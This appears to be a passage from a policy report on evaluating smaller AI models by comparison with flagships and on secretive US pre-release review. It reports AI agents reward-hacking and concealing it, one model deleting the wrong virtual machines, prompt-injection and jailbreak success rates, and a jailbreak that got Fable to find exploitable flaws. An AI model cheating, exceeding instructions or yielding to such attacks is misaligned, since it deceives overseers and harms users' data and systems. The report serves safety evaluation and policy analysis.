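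### How OpenAI used it for hacking

OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 had reached Critical in cybersecurity by having Sol look for unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers. Sol worked for days at a time with a large computing budget. It found credible memory flaws and partly exploited some of them, but never produced a complete attack. OpenAI said Sol's main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work.

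OpenAI then applied this result to Terra and Luna because they were weaker than Sol on substitute tests, such as its set of 63 hacking puzzles. Sol solved 96.7 per cent of the puzzles. Terra scored between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and Luna scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

A puzzle with a known answer is a poor test of whether a model can do days of research on a browser. However, the models ranked in the same order on ExploitGym, whose 869 tasks require turning a known flaw into a working attack. In August, the updated Sol passed OpenAI's High cutoff on a test of attacks on web applications, while the updated Luna did not.

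The best evidence comes from a test on simulated networks, because OpenAI published the result for each scenario. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials. On the 12 scenarios with results for both models, Sol passed 10 and Luna passed 7, all of which Sol also passed. Luna also passed a thirteenth scenario, for which Sol has no result. The inference depends on this kind of pattern, in which the weaker model can do nothing that the stronger one cannot.

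The pattern does not hold between generations. GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialist programming model from February 2026, passed a scenario about getting around a firewall that the August version of Sol failed. Sol may have failed by chance in its 16 trials, or it may have lacked a skill that an earlier model had. Either way, the results of a newer and generally stronger flagship are not always a safe upper limit on what an older or more specialised model can do.

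Together, these results make OpenAI's conclusion about Terra and Luna reasonable. It would be stronger if OpenAI had also run the browser test on Terra, which is closer to Sol than Luna is.

### What outside evaluators tested

The outside evaluations of dangerous abilities in the July system card are all for Sol.

| Evaluator | Subject | Result for Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Expert-level biology | 68.3% on its World-Class Bio test, against 59.7% for GPT-5.5 |
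| Irregular, a security company | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws | Solved 19 of 197 challenges |
| UK AI Security Institute | Expert hacking puzzles | 95%, against 85% for GPT-5.5 |
| METR | Length of software task it can complete | No robust result, because Sol cheated |

Testing the strongest model first is a sensible use of scarce experts, and it works well for ruling out a Critical rating. But OpenAI also rated Terra and Luna High, and comparing them with Sol can't establish or rule out that rating. The High rating for these cheaper models therefore relies on OpenAI's own tests.

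OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, based on replayed conversations and coding sessions, cover only Sol, not Luna. In coding sessions inside the company, Sol went beyond the user's instructions more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case, a user asked it to delete three virtual machines, but Sol could not find them and deleted data on three others instead. Luna's lower hacking score does not show whether it would exceed instructions more or less often than Sol.

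In the August update, OpenAI relied on a longer chain of comparisons. It did not repeat its tests of AI self-improvement, because the new Sol was about as capable as the July version, which had been below the High threshold. Clearing the new Luna therefore depends on the new Luna being no more capable than the new Sol, the new Sol being no more capable than the July version, and the July version's result being correct. Each assumption is plausible, but each one adds to the chance of error.

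### How Anthropic used it for weapons

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic ran both automated biological tests and tests with people before releasing Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5 because that model was not at the frontier.

On four automated tests related to known weapons, Haiku scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, but lower than Opus 5. Anthropic treated Haiku as CB-1, so leaving out the human trials did not weaken protection at that level. A trial could only have confirmed the rating or given Anthropic a reason to relax it.

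The omission matters more at CB-2, where Anthropic used the comparison to rule out a danger. It estimated that Haiku was worse at developing new weapons than Opus 5, and much worse than Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Since none of those models had reached CB-2, it concluded that Haiku had not either. An automated test can show whether a model answers a question correctly, but human trials also show how much a person gets done with the model's help. A model that explains things clearly could be more useful to a research team than its test scores suggest.

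Anthropic has not applied this comparison equally strictly to every model. The Sonnet 5 system card placed the model below the threshold for automated AI research because it was weaker than Mythos 5 on every automated test. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic said only that the model was weaker than Opus 5.5 on *most* tests, and the two are nearly equal on its general capability index, at 167.93 and 169.12. Sonnet 5.5's clearance for AI research is still convincing, because Opus 5.5 scored far below the level Anthropic would expect of a model able to replace its researchers. Sonnet 5.5 could be somewhat better than Opus 5.5 and still be well below the threshold.

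Google DeepMind could take a similar shortcut with its cheap Flash models, because its framework makes even the lighter checks optional for models behind the frontier.

### Where the ranking failed

Two of OpenAI's smaller models have outscored Sol on the same biology test. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about obscure practical knowledge, such as tricks that only people who have done an experiment would know. In July, Terra scored 84.1 per cent, the best in the GPT-5.6 family. In August, the updated Luna scored 82.97 per cent and again beat Sol.

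These reversals are weak evidence that the smaller models know more. Sol also passed the 80 per cent cutoff in August, so Luna's lead was less than 3 percentage points, or fewer than two questions out of 60. With so few questions, the standard error of a score near 84 per cent is almost 5 points. A test would need about 1,200 questions for a 3-point gap between two models to equal two standard errors, or somewhat fewer if the models were compared question by question.

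OpenAI also counts refusals as correct answers on this test. That is cautious when comparing a model with a threshold, but misleading when comparing two models, because the one that refuses more gets a higher score. Counting refusals this way raised GPT-5.4's result from 65 to 83.8 per cent, so part of Terra's lead could come from extra refusals.

OpenAI also suspects that the test is saturated. A saturated test cannot support the second premise even when the flagship scores higher, since the gap may be mostly chance. Very hard tests have the opposite problem. On the protein-binding test, GPT-5.4 scored 3.5 per cent and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent. Tests are most useful for ranking models when the models score somewhere in the middle.

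Haiku 5.5's result on an RNA test is harder to dismiss. The test is one of Anthropic's automated tests for CB-2, and MCNAIR dates its introduction to May 2026. A model predicts the properties of RNA sequences, then uses those predictions to design new sequences. Haiku made better predictions than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of the test, but it struggled with the design stage and with longer, open-ended research.

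A company that runs many tests can expect a weaker model to beat a stronger one occasionally. If the weaker model had a 10 per cent chance of winning each test, it would win at least one of ten independent tests about 65 per cent of the time. Anthropic could check for luck by repeating the prediction task with new sequences.

If the advantage is real, Anthropic replies that making a new weapon takes many skills and Haiku lacks some of them. That is a good reason to think Haiku could not do the work alone, but it is less reassuring if a user can take Haiku's predictions to a model that is better at design. Haiku also lacks the broader biology safeguards that Anthropic put on Opus 5.5, so its predictions may be easier to get. Anthropic should test the two models together before treating the prediction result as harmless.

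### Why good behaviour does not pass down

The comparison works for upper limits on ability. If the flagship cannot break into a well-defended browser, a weaker model probably can't either. But a strong model's success at things the developer wants done reliably, such as refusing a dangerous request or ignoring a trap, gives a buyer little evidence about how a weaker model will do.

Some of this reliability depends on how capable the model is. OpenAI found that its larger models were generally better at complex tasks that required them to avoid overwriting a user's work, and tended to make fewer factual errors. Other behaviour depends more on how the developer trained the model. The next table gives Anthropic's results for refusing harmful requests, measured without the extra safeguards in its products.

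| Model | Refused harmful coding requests | Refused harmful computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

The coding test used 61 prohibited requests, such as writing malware, and ran each ten times. The computer test used 112 tasks in areas such as surveillance and spreading harmful content. Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more often than Opus 5.5 on both, but on the computer tasks the gap is only three or four tasks and could be due to chance. The improvement from one Haiku to the next is much larger than any difference between the 5.5 models.

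Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9 per cent of the sensitive but permitted coding requests, compared with 88.7 per cent for Haiku 4.5, so it did not achieve this by refusing everything. It also responded appropriately throughout 98 or 99 per cent of long conversations in which a simulated user tried to get help with election abuse, a better result than any other recent Claude model that Anthropic tested.

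OpenAI's three models gave safe responses to nearly the same share of severe biological requests, from 94.3 per cent for Sol to 95.0 per cent for Terra.

Anthropic also runs its tests of covert behaviour directly on Haiku, because a less capable model can still pose that kind of risk.

### Hidden instructions

The tiers differ more when attackers hide instructions in emails or web pages. The overall failure rate within 15 attempts was 7.1 per cent for Haiku 5.5 and 1.0 per cent for Opus 5.5, and Haiku 5.5's rate varied widely between kinds of work.

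| Haiku 5.5's work | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Coding | 0.2% |
| Using software tools | 4.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 24.4% |

This risk is small for a business that uses Haiku to review code but considerable for one that uses it to click through websites. Anthropic promotes Haiku for browser use, so the weakness matters to ordinary customers. Neither Opus's result nor Haiku's average would have revealed the weakness.

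A second test makes Haiku look much safer. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it 200 times on each of 54 scenarios. Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed is at most 1.5 per cent, compared with 24.4 per cent for screen use in the other test. But the rate may be low because the attacker had learned tricks that worked on older models. It succeeded in 58 per cent of coding attempts against Haiku 4.5. Small models need tests with new attacks as well as ones that worked on their predecessors.

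Haiku 4.5 also shows that a general reputation for safety can mislead. When Anthropic released it in October 2025, The Decoder reported that it misbehaved less than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 and called it the safest Claude model so far. But attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Haiku 4.5 83.2 per cent of the time on the benchmark later used for Haiku 5.5.

OpenAI's models don't follow Anthropic's pattern. Luna, the smallest, did best against attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time on Sol, 3.32 per cent on Terra and 2.94 per cent on Luna. But Luna did worst in another OpenAI test, of attacks through web search and software tools, with a failure rate of 10.3 per cent, compared with 9.0 per cent for Sol and 5.4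 per cent for Terra. Size is evidently a poor guide to a model's vulnerability to prompt injection, and even a developer's own tests may rank its models differently.

### Cheating

An AI agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it makes a task look complete without doing it properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

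Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this across 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with those Faisal reports.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
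| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an older generation than the Gemini 4 models, so its result does not by itself show that cheap models cheat more. Comparing it with a larger Gemini 3.8 model would be fairer. The cheating rates of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which are in the same tier, differ by 10 percentage points, while those of Astra and the smaller Sol, which are from the same generation, differ by only 0.3. The 0.3-point gap means little because the uncertainty is wide. For Opus 5.5, the range is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

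The UK AI Security Institute also found no relation between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and its researchers suspect that training methods are responsible, according to CyberScoop. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. But the institute tested only five models, all at or near the frontier, so its results leave open whether small models cheat more.

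Even between two flagship models, it is unclear which tries to cheat more often. OpenAI's system card cites an AISI finding that Sol tried to cheat in 12 per cent of samples and GPT-5.5 in 15 per cent, but the later figures are 12.6 per cent for Sol and 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. Developers can't avoid the problem by asking a model whether it cheated, because AISI found that models did not consistently admit it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

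### Safeguards that differ between tiers

Developers also red-team the filters and monitors around a model, and those results apply to a smaller model only if it has the same protections. For example, with blocking turned off, OpenAI's best automated universal jailbreak barely reduced Sol's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks, from 83.6 to 83.0 per cent. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10 per cent of the time at first and never after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

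Luna does not have the classifiers that monitor Sol's internal activity. If those classifiers stopped the attack on Sol, it might still work on Luna. OpenAI can find out by trying the same attack on Luna, which takes little effort because the hard part was discovering the attack. Developers should test their smaller models against every jailbreak that works on a flagship.

A smaller model can be harder to jailbreak than a larger one. In November 2026, Gray Swan ran a public contest to get 24 models to break their rules. GPT-6.1 Terra did so in 0.3 per cent of attempts, the lowest rate of any model. But in Gray Swan's own tests of protections against weapons requests, Astra, the larger GPT-6.2 model, did slightly better than Sol. A single jailbreak attempt got chemical weapons help from Astra 1.4 per cent of the time and from Sol 2.3 per cent. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9 and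 3.3 per cent.

### Which tests a smaller model can inherit

For expensive tests of ability, such as trials with human participants or days of research on a browser, a developer can reasonably rely on its flagship model's result instead of testing a smaller model. The flagship should be well below the threshold, and the smaller model should be clearly weaker on cheaper tests of the same skill. The developer has to run those cheaper tests on the smaller model to establish that it is weaker.

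| Test | Can a smaller model inherit the result? |
|---|---|
| Long or human-run tests of a dangerous ability | Yes, if the flagship is well below the threshold and clearly stronger at that skill |
| Automated tests of the same ability | No |
| Any test for a threshold the flagship has crossed | No |
| Refusals and jailbreaks | No, but testers can reuse attacks found on the flagship |
| Hidden instructions | No, and it needs a separate result for each kind of work |
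| Cheating and unauthorised actions | No |
| Accuracy in the intended use | No |

Most of the tests in the "no" rows are automated, so running them on a small model costs relatively little. If a small model outscores the flagship on an automated test of a dangerous skill, the developer should repeat that test with new questions. If the small model outscores the flagship again, the developer should run the longer tests of that skill on the small model.

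Developers should also choose settings that suit what they are measuring. For its August update, OpenAI measured dangerous abilities at maximum reasoning effort, to find the most a model could do, and everyday safety at the lowest setting, where most use takes place. A comparison between tiers should apply the same rule to both models.

### An experiment to check the inference

Developers mostly skip the tests that would show whether a smaller model can be cleared by comparison with a larger one. They could pick several model families, run only the cheap automated tests on the smaller models, and record which ones they would clear. They would then run the full tests on every model, including the human trials and the long hacking tasks, to check whether those decisions were right.

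The experiment would need versions of the models that do not refuse, the same tools for each, and questions that were not in any model's training data. For hacking, it should compare the models at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of attempts. Researchers should publish results for each task, as OpenAI did for its simulated networks, because two models with similar averages may succeed at different tasks.

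The comparison should be judged by how often it would clear a model that is actually above the threshold. Even if 30 independent comparisons produced no such failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10 per cent. Showing that it was below 1 per cent would take about 300 comparisons with no failures. No single developer releases enough models for that, so companies would have to pool their results or add older models. Outside researchers could start without the companies by using open-weight families, in which anyone can download both the large and the small models.

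Testing should start with pairs in which the flagship is just below the threshold, since a small error there changes the answer. If small models in those pairs repeatedly passed tests that their flagships failed, developers would have to stop using the comparison for that skill. If small models beat their flagships only on short or saturated quizzes, and the advantage disappeared with new questions, developers would have a much better case for skipping the expensive tests on small models.

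## Does outside review before release leave developers able to plan?

Outside review is harder to schedule than a developer's own tests, because somebody else decides when it starts, what it looks for and when it ends. A developer can plan around a review if it knows five things in advance:

- the scope, meaning which models need review
- the criteria that a model has to meet
- the deadline by which the reviewer must answer
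- the decision-maker
- the route of appeal if the developer thinks the answer is wrong

A firm deadline for reviews can help a developer plan more than a short average wait. Suppose four in five reviews took 10 days and the rest took 60. The average would be only 20 days, but a developer that wanted to be 90 per cent sure of its launch date would have to allow for 60. With a firm 30-day limit, it would have to allow for only 30, even if the average review took longer.

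### The executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners. Anthropic chose that restriction itself, so it knew the terms. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the government's involvement to the Mythos announcement.

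President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Officials had argued for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory its review programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners.

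Developers can refuse to give access, but they cannot refuse to be assessed. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objects that the NSA decides through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order lets developers ask whether a model is covered, but officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". It states that it creates no mandatory licence, and it gives companies no new rights they could enforce in court.

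The wait before public release can also exceed 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, not to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If that stage took 13 days, as it did for GPT-5.6, a developer that used the full 30 days would need 43 days before general release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the government's period of access.

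### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were one model with two sets of safeguards, and only trusted partners could use Mythos. On 12 June, a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

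The government published neither the directive nor its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the basis was most likely the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security calls the breadth of this directive unprecedented.

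Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described what had prompted the directive. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Haiku stayed on sale throughout because the directive covered only Fable and Mythos.

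This comparison supports Anthropic's view that the finding was minor, but it does not show that officials were wrong to worry, because a technique that unlocks something harmless might, with more work, unlock something only the strongest model can do. Anthropic says this technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extremely strong.

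Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also stops harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security problems, according to a letter described by DW. Fable returned the next day, after a 19-day absence.

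Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers for weeks before releasing Fable, and together they spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic still lost its flagship model three days after release, so a developer can pass every review it knows about and still not be sure of its launch.

### GPT-5.6 waits as a family

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted to keep such abilities away from criminals and hostile states.

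OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and told the government which partners were taking part. The company said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' July *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for general release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Sol, Terra and Luna together on 9 July.

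The denial matters for planning. If officials never formally approve or refuse a release, they make no decision that a developer can appeal.

Terra and Luna were delayed 13 days along with Sol, and OpenAI's announcement gives no separate reason for delaying the two cheaper models. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, and Luna had scored below GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's hacking puzzles. Since GPT-5.5 was already on sale, delaying Terra and Luna probably kept little extra hacking ability from attackers. The best reasons for including them are that a low price lets an attacker make more attempts and that Luna has fewer safeguards than Sol. Those are reasons to test Luna's own safeguards, which might have taken less time than reviewing Sol.

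### The August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework the order required. It did not disclose the document, the tests or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials went through the framework with selected companies the next day, and most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings.

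Axios' August *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", but it would probably exclude many companies with less advanced systems. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited staff access and detailed logs. Officials from several agencies, rather than a single office, would take part.

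Officials reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible. That makes the tests more realistic, since reviewers can attack the same safeguards that customers will get. But it puts the review in the last weeks before launch, when a serious finding is most likely to delay the launch. OpenAI published the system card for its next flagship eight weeks after releasing GPT-5.6, so a full 30-day review would have taken more than half of that time.

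Open models are exempt from this review. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so putting both through the same review would add paperwork without providing equal protection. But nobody can recall an open model once it is released, which seems a better reason to review it beforehand than to exempt it.

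Critics also worry about the effect on competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, and another expert thought the exemption could help Chinese companies. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) also quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who replies that a scheme for cooperating with developers was never the right tool for Chinese models. The exemption does at least let developers of open models plan without allowing for federal review, including the developer of the small illustrative model from the earlier sections if that model is an open release.

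### The fight over publication

Developers who missed the August meetings have had little help since. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), several U.S. senators asked for a public, durable framework and an unclassified account of current policy within 30 days. On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for disclosure of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

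The government then released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations also asked the White House to publish the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) range from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity.

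In October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. By early November, the administration had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The framework was still unpublished in early December.

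Secrecy affects some developers more than others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that only big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A start-up building its first closed flagship model would have to ask the government whether the framework applied to it, and might not find out until late in training.

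### CAISI and the embedded evaluators

Government testing before release predates the order. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. Other large developers have since joined. CAISI has completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

These agreements let developers deal with an agency they know, but customers learn little from them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In June, Senator Ted Budd asked in the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The order gives the NSA, not CAISI, the power to designate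 models, so developers cannot assume that the people who tested their last model will decide about the next one.

Independent evaluators now work inside both companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, an evaluation nonprofit, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compares METR's staff to examiners who work inside a bank. Unlike bank examiners, who report to a regulator that can order changes, METR can only publish what it finds.

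OpenAI followed in November with agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could make a report much less useful because products change quickly.

Neither arrangement should make launch dates much harder to predict, because each company still makes its own release decisions. Illinois's yearly audits likewise do not hold up individual releases. Both arrangements could still give customers the kind of outside opinion that the federal process keeps secret.

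Small models may get less attention from outside reviewers. At Anthropic, access like an employee's would let METR examine a Haiku model if it chose to, but six people cannot study everything. At OpenAI, whether a small model is examined depends on the scope each assessor has agreed to. Outside testing has so far concentrated on flagship models. For example, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes external tests of Astra's alignment by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

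The UK institute has disclosed more publicly than CAISI. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which evaluated the models on a simulated company network whose designers had left no deliberate way in. Both models solved it. The institute had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do without them rather than what customers can get them to do. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. A result that arrives after launch can inform customers and later reviews, but it cannot help a developer choose the launch date.

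### Judging each model on its own

Supporters of case-by-case review can point out that the Amazon report would not have triggered any compute threshold or revenue test. The report concerned a weakness in Fable's safeguards, which nobody could have inferred from the model's training run. The Congressional Research Service says that early access gives agencies time to look for ways to use a model in attack or defence, and may reveal vulnerabilities sooner. Officials can also respond to an ability that nobody had thought to write into a rule.

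There is a good case for keeping some of this secret, because a detailed list of what reviewers look for might help an attacker, or a developer who wants to train a model just to pass the review. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* expects interventions to become more frequent as AI systems become more powerful, and suggests the government could also prohibit hazardous activities such as fully automating AI development. A fixed list would also soon be out of date if the dangers keep changing.

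The Congressional Research Service describes weaknesses in the voluntary design. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Government systems holding sensitive details about the strongest models would also be a new target for thieves.

Critics counter that the government has created a licence without the usual protections. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, get reasons for a refusal and challenge it. The Center for American Progress argues that the June directive turned a voluntary scheme into an implicit threat, because every developer saw what had happened to Anthropic. Conner, who wrote both the Center's analysis and the later Lawfare article, warns that officials could use secret approval to favour a political party or a company in which the president's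 family had invested.

Those examples are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether Commerce acted on security grounds, out of hostility to the company, or both. Even if the decision was sound, rival developers could not use it to work out what to avoid.

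The dispute is mainly about procedure, since Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept some government power to restrict models. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. The Center for American Progress would let Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models, provided there is mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

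The government could publish much of that procedure without exposing the tests. An examination board publishes the syllabus, the pass mark and the date of the results, but keeps the questions secret. Similarly, the government could publish the kinds of ability it tests, the time limit and the name of the deciding official, while keeping the exact hacking tasks classified.

Anthropic has proposed part of a syllabus for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four criteria:

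- how much ability it adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. Companies have an interest in lenient scoring, so a government body should set the level that triggers action. A shared scale would still let a developer estimate how officials will react to a new finding.

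### Scoring the federal process

The next table applies the five requirements to two closed models from the same large developer, as things stood in early December 2026.

| Requirement | Flagship | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Partly known: probably covered if it is state-of-the-art | Partly known: probably not covered, but may wait with the flagship |
| Criteria | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deadline | Partly known: up to 30 days, then a partner stage without a limit | Unknown if it waits with the flagship |
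| Decision-maker | Partly known: the NSA director designates, but several agencies review | Partly known, for the same reason |
| Route of appeal | None in the order | None in the order |

If each "partly known" counts as half a point, the flagship scores 1.5 out of 5 and the smaller model scores 1. The EU's notification rule is easier to plan around in most of these respects because it has a published compute threshold, a named authority and a court that can review that authority's decisions.

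The flagship's score may be too high, because the 30-day period is part of the voluntary framework. Commerce used a separate power against Fable, with no notice and no stated end date. Anthropic got its model back by improving the safeguards and negotiating, which took staff and contacts that a start-up would not have. Dean Ball, whom Zvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, expects the courts to settle such disputes eventually, but asks who outside the labs would have standing to sue. A lawsuit would also be a poor remedy for a company whose flagship may be out of date within months.

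The smaller model's low score matters less in practice because most such models will probably never face federal review. The uncertainty is greatest for cheap models launched alongside a flagship. OpenAI says its tiers can advance at different times, so it could release the next Luna separately and avoid a shared delay. However, if it wants to clear Luna by comparing it with the new flagship, it must test the flagship before releasing Luna. It doesn't have to release the flagship first, so a rule letting officials clear each model separately would remove most of the conflict.

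### How to tell whether review improves safety

It is unclear whether thirteen days of review made GPT-5.6 safer or only delayed its release. Comparing reviewed models with unreviewed ones would take too long to settle this. Suppose that half of unreviewed models were found to have a serious jailbreak within a month of launch, and that review cut the share to a quarter. Researchers would need about 58 models in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and there are not enough flagship models for that. The groups would not be comparable anyway, because the government chooses the most dangerous models for review.

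Counting weaknesses would give an answer sooner. Suppose a developer finds 40 jailbreaks before review. Reviewers who have not seen the list then find 30, of which 20 are already on it. The reviewers have found half of the developer's jailbreaks, so their 30 are probably about half of all that exist:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

The developer and the reviewers have together found 50 jailbreaks, including 10 that the developer missed, and about 10 more remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because some jailbreaks are so hard to find that both searches miss them. But if reviewers repeatedly found nothing new, the delay would be hard to justify.

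The developer should also record who found each weakness, how dangerous it was and whether it was fixed before launch. Developers keep improving safeguards while they wait, and a review should not get credit for fixes that the extra time alone would have produced. The change in jailbreak rates between the first day of the preview and the day of general release would show the total effect, and the record would show how much of it came from the reviewers.

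To find out whether smaller models need their own review, reviewers could attack Luna without using what they had learned from Sol. If almost every serious weakness in Luna also appeared in Sol, officials could review the flagship and allow the smaller model's release after a short check. If Luna had many weaknesses that Sol lacked, perhaps because of Luna's lighter safeguards, it would need a separate review even if it scored low on hacking tests.

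The government could publish how many models it reviewed, how long the median and slowest reviews took, and how often it asked for a delay or a change, without naming models or describing attacks. Developers could then plan for a realistic wait. The figures would also show whether officials treated similar models alike.

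## How developers and customers weigh the requirements against the risk

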